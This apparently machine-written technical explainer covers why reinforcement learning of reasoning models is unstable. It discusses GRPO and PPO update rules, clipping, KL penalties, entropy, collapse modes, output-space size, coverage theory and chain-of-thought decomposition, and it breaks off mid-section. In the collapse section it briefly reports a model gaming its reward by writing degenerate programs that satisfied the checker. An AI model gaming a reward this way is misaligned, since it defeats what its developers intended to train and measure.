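# Why reinforcement learning of reasoning models is unstable, and how the size of the output space affects exploration

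## How does reinforcement learning train a model to reason, and what does an unstable run look like?

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by grading the outcomes of its actions and making well-graded behaviour more likely. For a language model that writes out its reasoning, the training software has the model attempt a problem several times, checks the final answers with a program, and makes the reasoning in correct attempts more likely. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it is the usual way to turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. The process is fragile, and a run may improve for several hundred steps and then lose its gains, or settle early at a mediocre level. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random draws, sometimes end with very different results.

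### The training loop

A language model produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model takes the problem and whatever it has written so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The software draws one token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a stop token. In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, which is a rule that turns a situation into probabilities for the next action. The policy is written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before its answer. Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* defines reasoning in these systems as producing such steps.

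The reward usually ignores the reasoning steps. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a rollout (one complete output, including reasoning and answer) a reward of 1 if its final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and −1 otherwise. They rewrote their problems so that every answer is an integer, which makes the comparison reliable. For example, a problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6 now asks the model to write that answer as k − m√n and give k + m + n, which is 19. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. Wolfe notes in *GRPO++* that developers commonly remove easily guessed questions, such as multiple choice, for this reason.

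The most common algorithm for open reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One turn of its loop runs as follows:

1. The software picks a batch of problems, and the current policy writes a group of G rollouts for each. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per problem, of at most 1,024 tokens each; Yu and colleagues used 16, with a limit of 20,480 tokens.
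2. The checker scores every rollout.
3. The software compares each score with the others in its group. The result is the rollout's advantage, a measure of how much better or worse than average it did.
4. An optimiser changes the weights so that tokens in above-average rollouts become more probable and tokens in below-average rollouts less so. The changed policy then writes the next batch.

Direct-answer training uses the same loop without the chain of thought. The model is prompted to give only the answer, so a rollout is a few tokens long, whereas one with a chain of thought can run to thousands. The formulas are the same, but fewer tokens share each reward and the policy has fewer possible outputs.

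### The update rule

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from a basic policy-gradient estimate, equivalent to

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the problem plus the text so far at step t, $a_t$ is the token sampled from the policy, $p_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of that token under the policy, and $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage. The sum runs over all N tokens in the sampled batch. Moving the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log p_t$ makes the token more probable, so the update moves them in that direction when the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative.

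Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues proposed, takes its advantages from a second network that learns to predict the reward. GRPO drops this network and uses the group instead:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of the i-th rollout and std is the standard deviation. The index t appears only on the left, because every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for the change. The second network costs memory and computation, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last one.

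Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the group has four rollouts. Rollout A computes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and adds them to get 408, which is right. Rollout B uses the same method but miscalculates 17 × 4 as 64 and answers 404. Rollout C computes 20 × 24 = 480 and 3 × 24 = 72, but subtracts incorrectly and answers 418. Rollout D answers 400 with no working. If the checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433, so A has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and B, C and D each have an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

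Rollouts A and B share the same text up to "17 × 4 =", where A continues with "68" and B with "64". Suppose the policy gives "68" a probability of 0.6, "64" a probability of 0.3, and all other tokens a combined 0.1 (treating each number as a single token). The policy computes these probabilities from one raw score per token. For a token with probability π, the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability with respect to that token's score is 1 − π if it is the chosen token and −π if it is not. Rollout A contributes 1.73 × 0.4 = +0.69 to the score of "68" and −1.73 × 0.3 = −0.52 to that of "64". Rollout B contributes +0.35 and −0.40. The totals are +1.04 for "68" and −0.92 for "64", which the optimiser then scales down to a small step.

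So far this is what we want, but C's first two calculations were correct, and their tokens get the same advantage of −0.58 as the faulty subtraction that followed. The policy therefore becomes slightly less likely to repeat those correct steps. If all four rollouts had failed, or all had succeeded, every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to the update.

Sampling is expensive, so the software often makes several updates from one batch. After the first of them, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts. The importance ratio measures the difference for each token:

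$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{p_{i,t}}{p^{\,\mathrm{old}}_{i,t}}$$

Here $p_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current policy gives to token t of rollout i, given the problem and the text before it, and $p^{\,\mathrm{old}}_{i,t}$ is the probability that the same token had at the time of sampling. A ratio of 1.5 means that the token is now half as probable again as when the policy wrote it. GRPO inherits from PPO an objective built on this ratio. Each token contributes

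$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t},\ c_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t}\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts in the group and over the sampled problems, and maximises the result. Here $D_{i,t}$ is a measure of drift explained below, and $c_{i,t}$ is the ratio after clipping to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ often 0.2. Clipping replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of that range. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the ratio passes 1.2; for one with a negative advantage, it stops growing once the ratio falls below 0.8. The minimum leaves the opposite cases unclipped, so a token that has moved the wrong way still receives a correction.

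Schulman and colleagues introduced clipping because repeated updates on the same data often produced "destructively large policy updates". They tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. One task accounts for the negative average, and the networks were tiny next to a language model, but the size of the gap explains why nearly every later method keeps some form of clipping. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping only limits the incentive to move further and does not bound the ratio itself. Lambert explains in *Lecture 4* that when the software makes only one update from each whole batch, the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect.

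The last term of the objective is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the current policy with a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this training. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence for each token as $x - \log x - 1$, with $x = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, which is zero when both models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. Researchers disagree on whether to keep the penalty. Yu and colleagues removed it, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, while *Scaling Up RL* (2025) retained it to prevent runaway drift.

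Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)$$

with the sum running over the vocabulary. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and about 0.69 when two tokens have half each. A policy with low entropy writes nearly the same rollout every time, and then there is little in the group to compare.

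### A model that generates its own data

Supervised fine-tuning, the older way of teaching a model to solve problems, raises the probability of each token in finished solutions. Formally, it is the policy gradient with every advantage set to 1 and the text supplied from outside. Because the solutions don't come from the model, a bad update doesn't make the next batch worse, and training on that batch helps correct the model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the solutions it trains on, so an update that damages the model can also make the next batch worse.

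*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) demonstrates this loop with an experiment that deliberately trained a model on a single problem for which bare final answers earned a high reward. The model's average output shrank from 511 tokens to 46 within 58 steps, mostly in the first 20, and its accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks fell afterwards. Once the model had almost stopped writing derivations, there were few left in the batch to reward. A single poisoned example is weak evidence of how often ordinary runs go this way, but it shows how quickly the loop can reinforce itself.

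The gradients are also noisier than in supervised training, by orders of magnitude according to Lambert, because they come from random rollouts rather than labelled text. When training goes well, this noise may not make results vary much more between runs. *SD-Search* (2026) compared search-using models across five seeds and found the supervised model only slightly more consistent than two trained by reinforcement learning. When training goes less well, Yu and colleagues report that minor changes to data or settings grow over the iterations into large differences in outcome.

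### Four kinds of instability

Researchers use "unstable" for at least four things: a sudden collapse, a gradual loss of variety in the policy's outputs, a plateau that comes too early, and large differences between runs that should give similar results. These can occur together, but they look different on the training curves. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a catalogue of failed runs on one or a few GPUs, reports that most failures show up on other curves 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks down. This section gives his warning levels alongside the ranges that Lambert teaches.

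| Curve | Healthy run | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Steady rise (Lambert) | Spikes, oscillation or a flat line (Lambert); no spread left within groups (Verma) |
| Entropy | Slow fall (Lambert) | Slide from about 0.4 to below 0.05 (Verma) |
| Gradient size | A cap of 1.0 is standard (Verma) | Sudden spikes (Verma) |
| Output length | Level or rising slightly (Lambert) | Unbroken rise (Lambert) |
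| KL from the reference model | Gradual rise to between 2 and 5 (Lambert) | Above 10 (Lambert); above about 0.5 (Verma) |

The two sources' figures for KL differ by a factor of twenty, and both sources describe their figures as rough guides that vary with the model and the task. A sudden change in a curve is therefore better evidence of trouble than any particular value.

Collapse is a lasting fall in reward or accuracy. In *ProRetrieval* (2026), GRPO trained a model to write search programs for e-commerce data. The score peaked at 0.809 at step 300, slipped after step 550 and dropped sharply by step 1,200, as the model found degenerate programs that satisfied the reward. DAPO, a modified version of GRPO from Yu and colleagues, reached the same peak and held it, and both algorithms stayed stable on email data. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) defines collapse numerically. It counts a run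 as collapsed when its reasoning falls below a set length (500 tokens on the MATH-500 benchmark) and its accuracy stays at least 5% below the peak for 200 consecutive steps. The 200-step requirement excludes brief dips, but the length condition is too narrow for general use because outputs can also grow too long. In the experiments of *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), training typically broke down once 10 to 15% of outputs exceeded the length limit. Entropy can also either rise or fall. It falls towards zero in the type of collapse Verma sees most often, but *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), which studies a related training method, found that entropy and gradient size rose together in the run that collapsed.

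Loss of variety is harder to see, because the reward may keep rising while it happens. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves one and never the other. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at k = 8 the first model reaches 99.6% and the second is still at 50%. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports results for three seeds of GRPO on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Pass@1 was between 7.6 and 8.7% and pass@256 between 43.3 and 47.8%, and the seed with the lowest pass@1 had the highest pass@256.

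Entropy gives an earlier but less certain indication. Yu and colleagues saw it fall quickly under plain GRPO while the rollouts in some groups became nearly identical, but it also falls in healthy runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an ordinary small run on grade-school word problems in which entropy dropped from 0.72 to about 0.11 within 120 steps and stayed there, while accuracy more than doubled over the whole run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* compares two runs that had almost the same entropy at every step, although one performed much better throughout. Low entropy alone does not show that a run has gone wrong, but it is a reason to measure pass@k.

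Every run levels off eventually, so a plateau counts as a failure only against some knowledge of what was possible. The same study fits accuracy R after an amount of computation C with an S-shaped curve,

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, A the ceiling, B the steepness, and $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ the point at which half the gain has arrived. An early plateau is a low A. Yu and colleagues met one when their first GRPO run reached 30 points on AIME, though DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same base model and they themselves later reached 50. The reward curve alone could not have told them that 30 was low. A second trace sometimes helps: if the spread of rewards within groups goes to zero along with the gradient, the groups have become unanimous and learning has stopped for want of contrast. Verma files this under collapse, though the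 reward need not fall at all.

Researchers have to repeat a run with different seeds to see how much the results vary. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle using four seeds and otherwise identical settings. Two runs ended at 7.7% accuracy and two between 43 and 47%, so the average of 26.4% is far from the result of any run. With the same seeds and a curriculum that controlled problem difficulty, no run ended below 19%, so the seeds alone did not cause the 7.7% results. Stable recipes on larger models show far less spread. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations across three seeds of about half a percentage point or less at 32 billion parameters, and 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion.

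A run's settings can affect its stability even when its random seed does not. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, accuracy peaked at step 30 and then fell 10 points because the learning rate (the size of each update) was too high. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) tested runs that made 32 updates from each batch of rollouts. At each learning rate that led to collapse, all three seeds collapsed in the same batch: the first batch at a rate of 10⁻⁶, the second at 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the tenth at 10⁻⁷.

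## How large is the output space, and does its size matter?

A model that reasons for thousands of tokens has an enormous number of possible outputs, and only some of them end in the right answer. Pretrained models can learn in a space this large because pretraining has already moved most of the probability onto sensible text. Experiments with agents that learned language from scratch, using the same methods in far smaller spaces, support the idea that training is unstable when the space is too large to search.

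### Counting the outputs

Take a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and an output of 10,000 tokens. Each position allows 150,000 choices, so the number of possible outputs is

$$150{,}000^{10{,}000} \approx 10^{51{,}761}$$

In direct-answer training, a yes/no question has two sensible outputs, and a question whose answer is an integer from 0 to 999 has 1,000. These sizes are nominal, meaning they count every output the format allows. Nearly all of the $10^{51{,}761}$ possible outputs are strings of unrelated word fragments that a trained model would almost never write.

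Entropy gives a better idea of what the model might actually write. A policy with entropy H at some step is as uncertain as one that chooses evenly among $e^H$ tokens. Suppose that the entropy averages 0.3 nats per token (the nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). Since $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$, the model has about 1.35 live options per step. Entropies add up along the output, so the effective output space contains about

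$$e^{0.3 \times 10{,}000} = e^{3{,}000} \approx 10^{1{,}303}$$

outputs. The average hides a very uneven pattern. The same figure would result if nine tokens in ten were certain and the tenth were an even choice among 20. Low entropy doesn't make the space small, either. At 0.05 nats per token, where Verma's warning zone begins, an output of this length still has about $10^{217}$ live versions.

Most of these versions differ only in wording. One rollout begins "17 × 20 = 340" and another "First, 17 times 20 is 340", and both reach the same answer. The effective output space can therefore be huge even when the success rate is high.

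### The chance of success

Let p be the probability that a single rollout is correct:

$$p = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where x is the problem and the sum runs over every output y that ends in the right answer. If the software keeps sampling from an unchanged policy, the first success comes at sample k with probability $(1-p)^{k-1}p$, and the expected number of samples is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,(1-p)^{k-1}p = \frac{1}{p}$$

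The size of the output space does not appear in this result. It can lengthen the wait only by lowering p.

If a policy chooses evenly among N outputs, M of them correct, its probability p of producing a correct one is M/N. Size is decisive in this case, because each incorrect output added to the space raises N without raising M. But a pretrained policy gives some outputs much higher probability than others. Suppose a model guesses evenly among 1,000 three-digit answers when it has to answer directly, but gets one rollout in five right when it writes out its working. It then needs 1,000 samples on average to get its first success by answering directly, but only five when it writes out its working, even though that output space is much larger.

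Even with only 1,000 possible answers, finding the right one can take far more than 1,000 samples. If the model puts most of its probability on a wrong answer and gives the right one a probability of one in a million, the expected wait is a million samples. Trying each answer in turn would take at most 1,000 checks, but reinforcement learning samples from the policy, so it rarely tries answers that the policy gives a low probability.

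GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every rollout fails, so p also determines how many groups are useful. The table gives the chance that a group contains at least one correct rollout, for the group sizes used in *DAPO* (16) and *DeepSeekMath* (64).

| p | Expected samples to first success | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 15% | 47% |
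| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.64% |

At p = 0.001, more than 98% of the groups of 16 are wasted because they contain no successes. The few successes also influence which solution the policy settles on, as the next section explains.

### Experiments in which size defeated learning

*Learning to Model the World With Language* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2024) contains the cleanest test of vocabulary size. Its agent, Dynalang, moves around a simulated room and answers questions such as what colour the ball is. The objects stay in place but their colours change, so the agent has to go and look. At each step it outputs a movement and one word, and it earns a reward for naming the right colour. With a vocabulary of 15 words, it learned the task from scratch. It failed to learn the same task when dummy tokens were added to bring the vocabulary to 10,000. An agent guessing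 at random would say the right word once in 15 attempts on average with the small vocabulary, but only once in 10,000 with the large one.

Lin and colleagues then restored the performance without removing any tokens. Dynalang includes a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see and read next. The researchers added a KL-divergence penalty for choosing words that the world model rated as unlikely. With this language prior, the agent did as well with 10,000 tokens as it had with 15. The large number of tokens was therefore harmful only when the agent lacked information about which words were plausible. The researchers describe the intractable number of actions as the likely cause of the failure, but they did not isolate it further. The agent's training objective also rewarded entropy, which may have worsened the failure by encouraging the agent to spread probability over the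 dummy tokens.

A stricter remedy is to forbid unlikely words. *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Quispe and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called TrufLL. The agent sees a picture and an answer, and has to write a question that leads a separate question-answering model to give that answer. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, and the agent may choose only from words that pass a test based on those probabilities. In the version that worked best on simple computer-generated scenes, a word needed a probability above 5%, so the agent never had more than 19 words to choose from.

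The vocabulary for these scenes had only 86 words, yet an agent without the mask barely learned. After 50,000 training episodes, its questions produced the intended answer 17% of the time. With the mask, the rate was 48% when the language model was trained on other text about similar scenes, and 56% when it was trained on the task's own questions. A model that first imitated those questions and then went through ordinary reinforcement learning reached 44%. Martin and colleagues also used a measure from *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) called "peakiness", the share of probability on the ten most frequent words. It was 26% without the mask and practically 100% with it, so the unmasked agent was still spreading its choices widely when training ended.

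The effect of a mask on p is easy to calculate. If the allowed words at step t hold a share $m_t$ of the policy's probability, the mask divides the probability of each allowed word by $m_t$. A correct output that survives at every step becomes more probable by the factor

$$\prod_t \frac{1}{m_t}$$

If a policy chooses evenly among 86 words, a mask that leaves 10 of them at each of 10 steps makes every sentence that remains possible about two billion times as probable. But if the mask removes a word that every correct output needs, p falls to zero and more sampling won't help. TrufLL's questions also became less varied. Ten questions the agent wrote for the same picture and answer scored 0.95 on a measure of mutual overlap, compared with 0.46 for the pretrained model with ordinary reinforcement learning.

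Softer guidance had different results in the two experiments. A KL penalty was enough for Dynalang to succeed, but when Martin and colleagues penalized their unmasked agent for straying from the language model, it still scored only 14 to 17%. One difference is that Dynalang needed one correct word, whereas the other agent had to write a whole question before it received any reward. A penalty that makes plausible words somewhat more likely may be enough for a single choice but too weak for a long series of them.

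### What pretraining changes

Earlier researchers had often reported that simple policy-gradient methods fail in action spaces as large as that of language. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) attributes those failures to random or weak starting points. The paper examines a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained on example dialogues. At each step after the first token of a reply, the most probable token held about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary held more than 90%.

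If the policy really chooses among so few tokens, its updates should be less erratic than in classical reinforcement learning, and the usual safeguards should matter less. Ahmadian and colleagues tested this by removing clipping from PPO, which did not lower the reward. Even when clipping was on, it affected less than 5% of the loss on average. But in Schulman and colleagues' robotics tasks, where the networks started from scratch, removing clipping ruined the average score.

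This evidence comes from training on human preferences, where a learned model scores short replies. In one comparison, most methods produced replies averaging 16 to 62 tokens. Concentration at each step is weaker evidence about long outputs. If tokens outside the top 16 hold 10% of the probability at each step, a 50-token reply avoids all of them about once in 200 attempts, and a 10,000-token chain of thought practically never does. A long rollout will contain many unusual tokens, and its success depends on whether the model can recover from the bad ones.

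In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Starting from models given only two worked examples in the prompt, PPO raised accuracy from 5% to 32% for the smaller model and from 3% to 41% for the larger one. The best results came after about 30,000 rollouts. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $10^{450}$ possible solutions of 100 tokens, so the training sampled a tiny fraction of the space. It worked because the models already gave correct solutions a high enough probability to appear among 30,000 rollouts.

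Havrilla and colleagues conclude that exploration in text would be impossible without the pretrained prior, but that the prior also appears to limit it. After light supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's first-answer accuracy by seven percentage points and its pass@96 by four, from 76% to 80%. Because training converged quickly and pass@96 rose only modestly, they infer that the models mostly drew on solutions they could already produce. The experiments used older, small models and short training, so they provide little evidence about what models can discover in longer runs.

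Making the policy more random to help it explore can destabilize training. A higher sampling temperature flattens the token probabilities, which enlarges the effective output space. When Havrilla and colleagues used a high temperature on models without supervised fine-tuning, training often collapsed, and they had to lower it to 0.2, though they could use 0.7 for fine-tuned models. The extra outputs were mostly bad, so p fell as the output space grew.

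### Coverage

The dependence on the starting model also has a theory. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the quality of a base model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by its coverage coefficient:

$$C = \max_{x,\,y}\ \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi^\star$ is the policy that maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. If $\pi^\star$ produces some output 1,000 times as often as the base model does, C is at least 1,000. Informally, C is the number of outputs one must draw from the base model before a high reward turns up by chance, so a low value is good.

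For rewards of 1 and 0, the link to 1/p is exact. The best policy multiplies the base model's probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the reward, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. For a single problem that the base model solves with probability p, this gives

$$C = \frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}} \le \frac{1}{p}$$

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, C is about 957, and it approaches 1,000 as β shrinks. Since p is the combined probability of all correct outputs, having a million ways to word a solution does not increase C. With many problems, C is the value for the worst one, so it is a pessimistic measure of a training set that mixes easy and very hard problems.

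Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage is costly for every algorithm that learns by sampling from the model and asking for rewards. They construct a case with one hidden good output. In that case an algorithm must either check at least an eighth of all possible outputs or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

$$\min\left(C,\ e^{1/(2\beta)},\ e^{\beta^2 d/2}\right)$$

where d is the number of adjustable weights in their simplified model. The algorithm can wait for the hidden output to appear, which takes about C samples, or search blindly through the weights for a policy that favours it, which takes exponentially long in d. The size of the output space enters only through the hopeless option of checking a fixed share of everything.

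Clever exploration can make the number of reward checks independent of C, but not the amount of sampling. This helps a lot when each check is a human rating or a slow laboratory test. It helps much less in RLVR, where a program checks most answers with very little compute and sampling takes far more.

An algorithm that Foster and colleagues call SpannerSampling comes close to this limit. It works in two phases:

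1. It draws many pairs of outputs from the base model and requests rewards only for pairs that differ in a way it has not yet seen. This builds a small, varied set of examples.
2. It fits a reward model to the examples, then draws more outputs from the base model and keeps those that the reward model rates highly, ignoring its predictions wherever the examples say too little. The new rewards improve the reward model, and the phase repeats.

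For rewards between 0 and 1 and a final policy within ε of the best, the costs are

$$n_{\text{checks}} = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\beta\min(\varepsilon,\beta)}\right),\qquad n_{\text{samples}} = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{C}{\beta^2}\right) n_{\text{checks}}^2$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Neither cost depends on the number of possible outputs. But the second can be very large, and even after training, each output from the final policy takes up to about C draws from the base model. The guarantee also covers only linear softmax policies, which correspond roughly to a network whose weights are all frozen except those in the last layer. Ordinary training software explores by sampling from the policy it is training. For this restricted family, Foster and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, that no method of that kind can be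 efficient in both checks and computation.

Output length matters a great deal in this theory. Suppose that a solution takes 20 decisions and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. At each step the best policy is at most twice as likely as the base model to choose the right token, so the token-level coverage is 2. Over the whole output, the ratio is $2^{20}$, or about a million. An algorithm that samples only complete outputs needs computation that grows with this larger ratio. Foster and colleagues show that a variant of their method, which restarts from partial outputs and learns the last decisions first, can instead use computation that grows with the token-level coverage. The variant requires a stronger assumption, that a step-by-step policy of the same simple form can represent the best policy, and they present it as a proof of concept.

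### Splitting one large choice into small ones

If longer outputs multiply the chances of error, it may seem odd that chain of thought helps at all. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, explain it by treating an answer as a choice among N possibilities. They argue that the error rate of a well-trained model that answers in one step scales as

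$$E_{\text{direct}} = c\,N^{2/d}D^{-1/d}$$

where D is the number of training examples, c is a constant and d is now the number of dimensions along which the inputs effectively vary. A chain of thought replaces this choice with n smaller ones that have $m_1, \dots, m_n$ options, and the product of these numbers is N. The chance of an error somewhere is at most the sum of the chances at each step:

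$$E_{\text{steps}} \le c\,D^{-1/d}\sum_{k=1}^{n} m_k^{2/d}$$

Suppose the answer has three digits, so N = 1,000, and let d = 2 to keep the arithmetic simple. Answering directly gives a relative error of 1,000. Choosing the digits one at a time gives a relative error of 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. The output is longer, but no step involves more than ten options.

Splitting a choice into too many steps increases the error. If each step has m options, the sum is $(\ln N/\ln m)\,m^{2/d}$, which is smallest at $m = e^{d/2}$. In the example, the relative error is lowest, at 19, with about seven steps, and rises to 28 with 20 steps. When the original choice is small, even splitting it into two steps can increase the error. With ten possible answers and d = 6, the relative error is 2.2 for one step and 2.9 for two.

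Nadgir and colleagues also measured how uncertain a real model is at each step. When they gave the open model Qwen3-32B human-written solutions to GSM8K problems, its next-token entropy was about a tenth of that on ordinary encyclopedia text. When they told it to output only the answer, its entropy was about as high as on the encyclopedia text. Spreading the problem over many tokens left little uncertainty at each one.

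This analysis concerns the errors of trained predictors, and its experiments did not use reinforcement learning. It is relevant to exploration because it bears on p. If a solution needs n decisions and decision k succeeds with probability $q_k$ given the earlier ones, then p is the product of the $q_k$. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the chance of sampling a correct solution decays exponentially with the length of the chain. That is true when every step is necessary and equally risky. At 95% per step, five steps succeed 77% of the time and fifty steps only 8%. But a model that breaks one hard decision into several easy ones raises the $q_k$ as well as n. Replacing a single decision that has a 1% chance of success with five that each have a 95% chance reduces the expected number of samples needed for a correct solution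 from 100 to 1.3.

Longer reasoning therefore makes exploration easier if it makes individual decisions sufficiently more reliable or leaves room to correct mistakes. In tests on GSM8K and a harder set of competition problems, Nadgir and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model made the fewest errors at intermediate reasoning lengths. They varied the length by changing the instructions and do not regard the result as definitive proof of an optimal length.

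### Changing the unit of action

Treating each token as an action is convenient, but reinforcement learning doesn't require it. Ahmadian and colleagues treated each complete reply as one action. This makes the nominal number of actions as large as the whole output space, yet the results were as good as with tokens or better. On a summarisation task, judges preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 70.7% of the time with whole replies as actions and 70.4% with tokens. The policy still produced each reply token by token, so the change affected how the algorithm assigned rewards but did not change p.

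Other researchers have tried to make the set of actions smaller. Yang and colleagues describe two systems, BWArea and its successor CoLA, that learn a compact set of latent actions, which are internal codes with no fixed meaning in words. The policy selects a code, and a language model turns it into tokens. In principle, this lets the policy explore among a few meaningful alternatives and leaves the grammar to the language model. According to the survey, as of June 2026 researchers had tested such systems only at moderate model sizes, so it is unknown whether the advantage holds in large reasoning models.

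Researchers can also add actions that are not words. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen2.5 models special actions for using outside tools. For example, one action switches the model from writing text to operating a calculator, and the model can then choose only among the calculator's buttons until the calculation is finished. This slightly increases the total number of actions, but the model has very few options at each step inside the tool. To get the model to try the new actions, the researchers copied the new actions' initial weights from related words such as "calculate". When every rollout for a problem failed, they also trained on extra rollouts in which the software had forced a switch to the tool at a plausible point.

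On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 84% of the problems. With the best competing method, in which the model wrote calculator commands as ordinary text, it solved 67%. In a further comparison using ordinary GRPO, the new actions alone raised accuracy on Countdown from 58% to 75%, and adding forced rollouts raised it to 80%. On plain arithmetic, however, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than one that wrote its commands as text. Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters on calculator and sorting tasks, with outputs of at most 1,024 tokens, far shorter than the chains of thought in which exploration is hardest.

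## Why do models get stuck on a worse solution?

Reinforcement learning strengthens a method only when the policy tries it and it succeeds. If a model nearly always takes a mediocre shortcut, training will mostly reinforce that shortcut. A better method takes many samples to find at the start, and training can then make it even rarer. Some runs still find the better method and others don't, which is one reason why runs with identical settings can end so differently.

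### The softmax trap

The mechanism is easiest to see in a bandit, a simplified problem in which the policy makes one choice and receives one reward. Let each option a be a whole method of solving a problem. The policy gives it a raw score $\theta_a$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_a = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}},\qquad \bar r = \sum_b \pi_b r_b$$

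Here $r_a$ is the reward for option a and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Raising $\theta_a$ slightly raises $\pi_a$ at the rate $\pi_a(1-\pi_a)$ and lowers every other $\pi_b$ at the rate $\pi_a\pi_b$. The effect on the average reward, which is also the expected push that the policy gradient gives to the logit, is

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi_a r_a - \pi_a\sum_b \pi_b r_b = \pi_a\,(r_a-\bar r)$$

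Training pushes the model toward an option in proportion to the option's probability times its advantage, so the model is slow to learn a rare option, however good it is. Suppose a model has three methods, each with a fixed reward, and the average reward is 0.598.

| Method | Probability | Reward | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.98 | 0.6 | +0.0020 |
| Better method | 0.01 | 1.0 | +0.0040 |
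| Bad method | 0.01 | 0 | −0.0060 |

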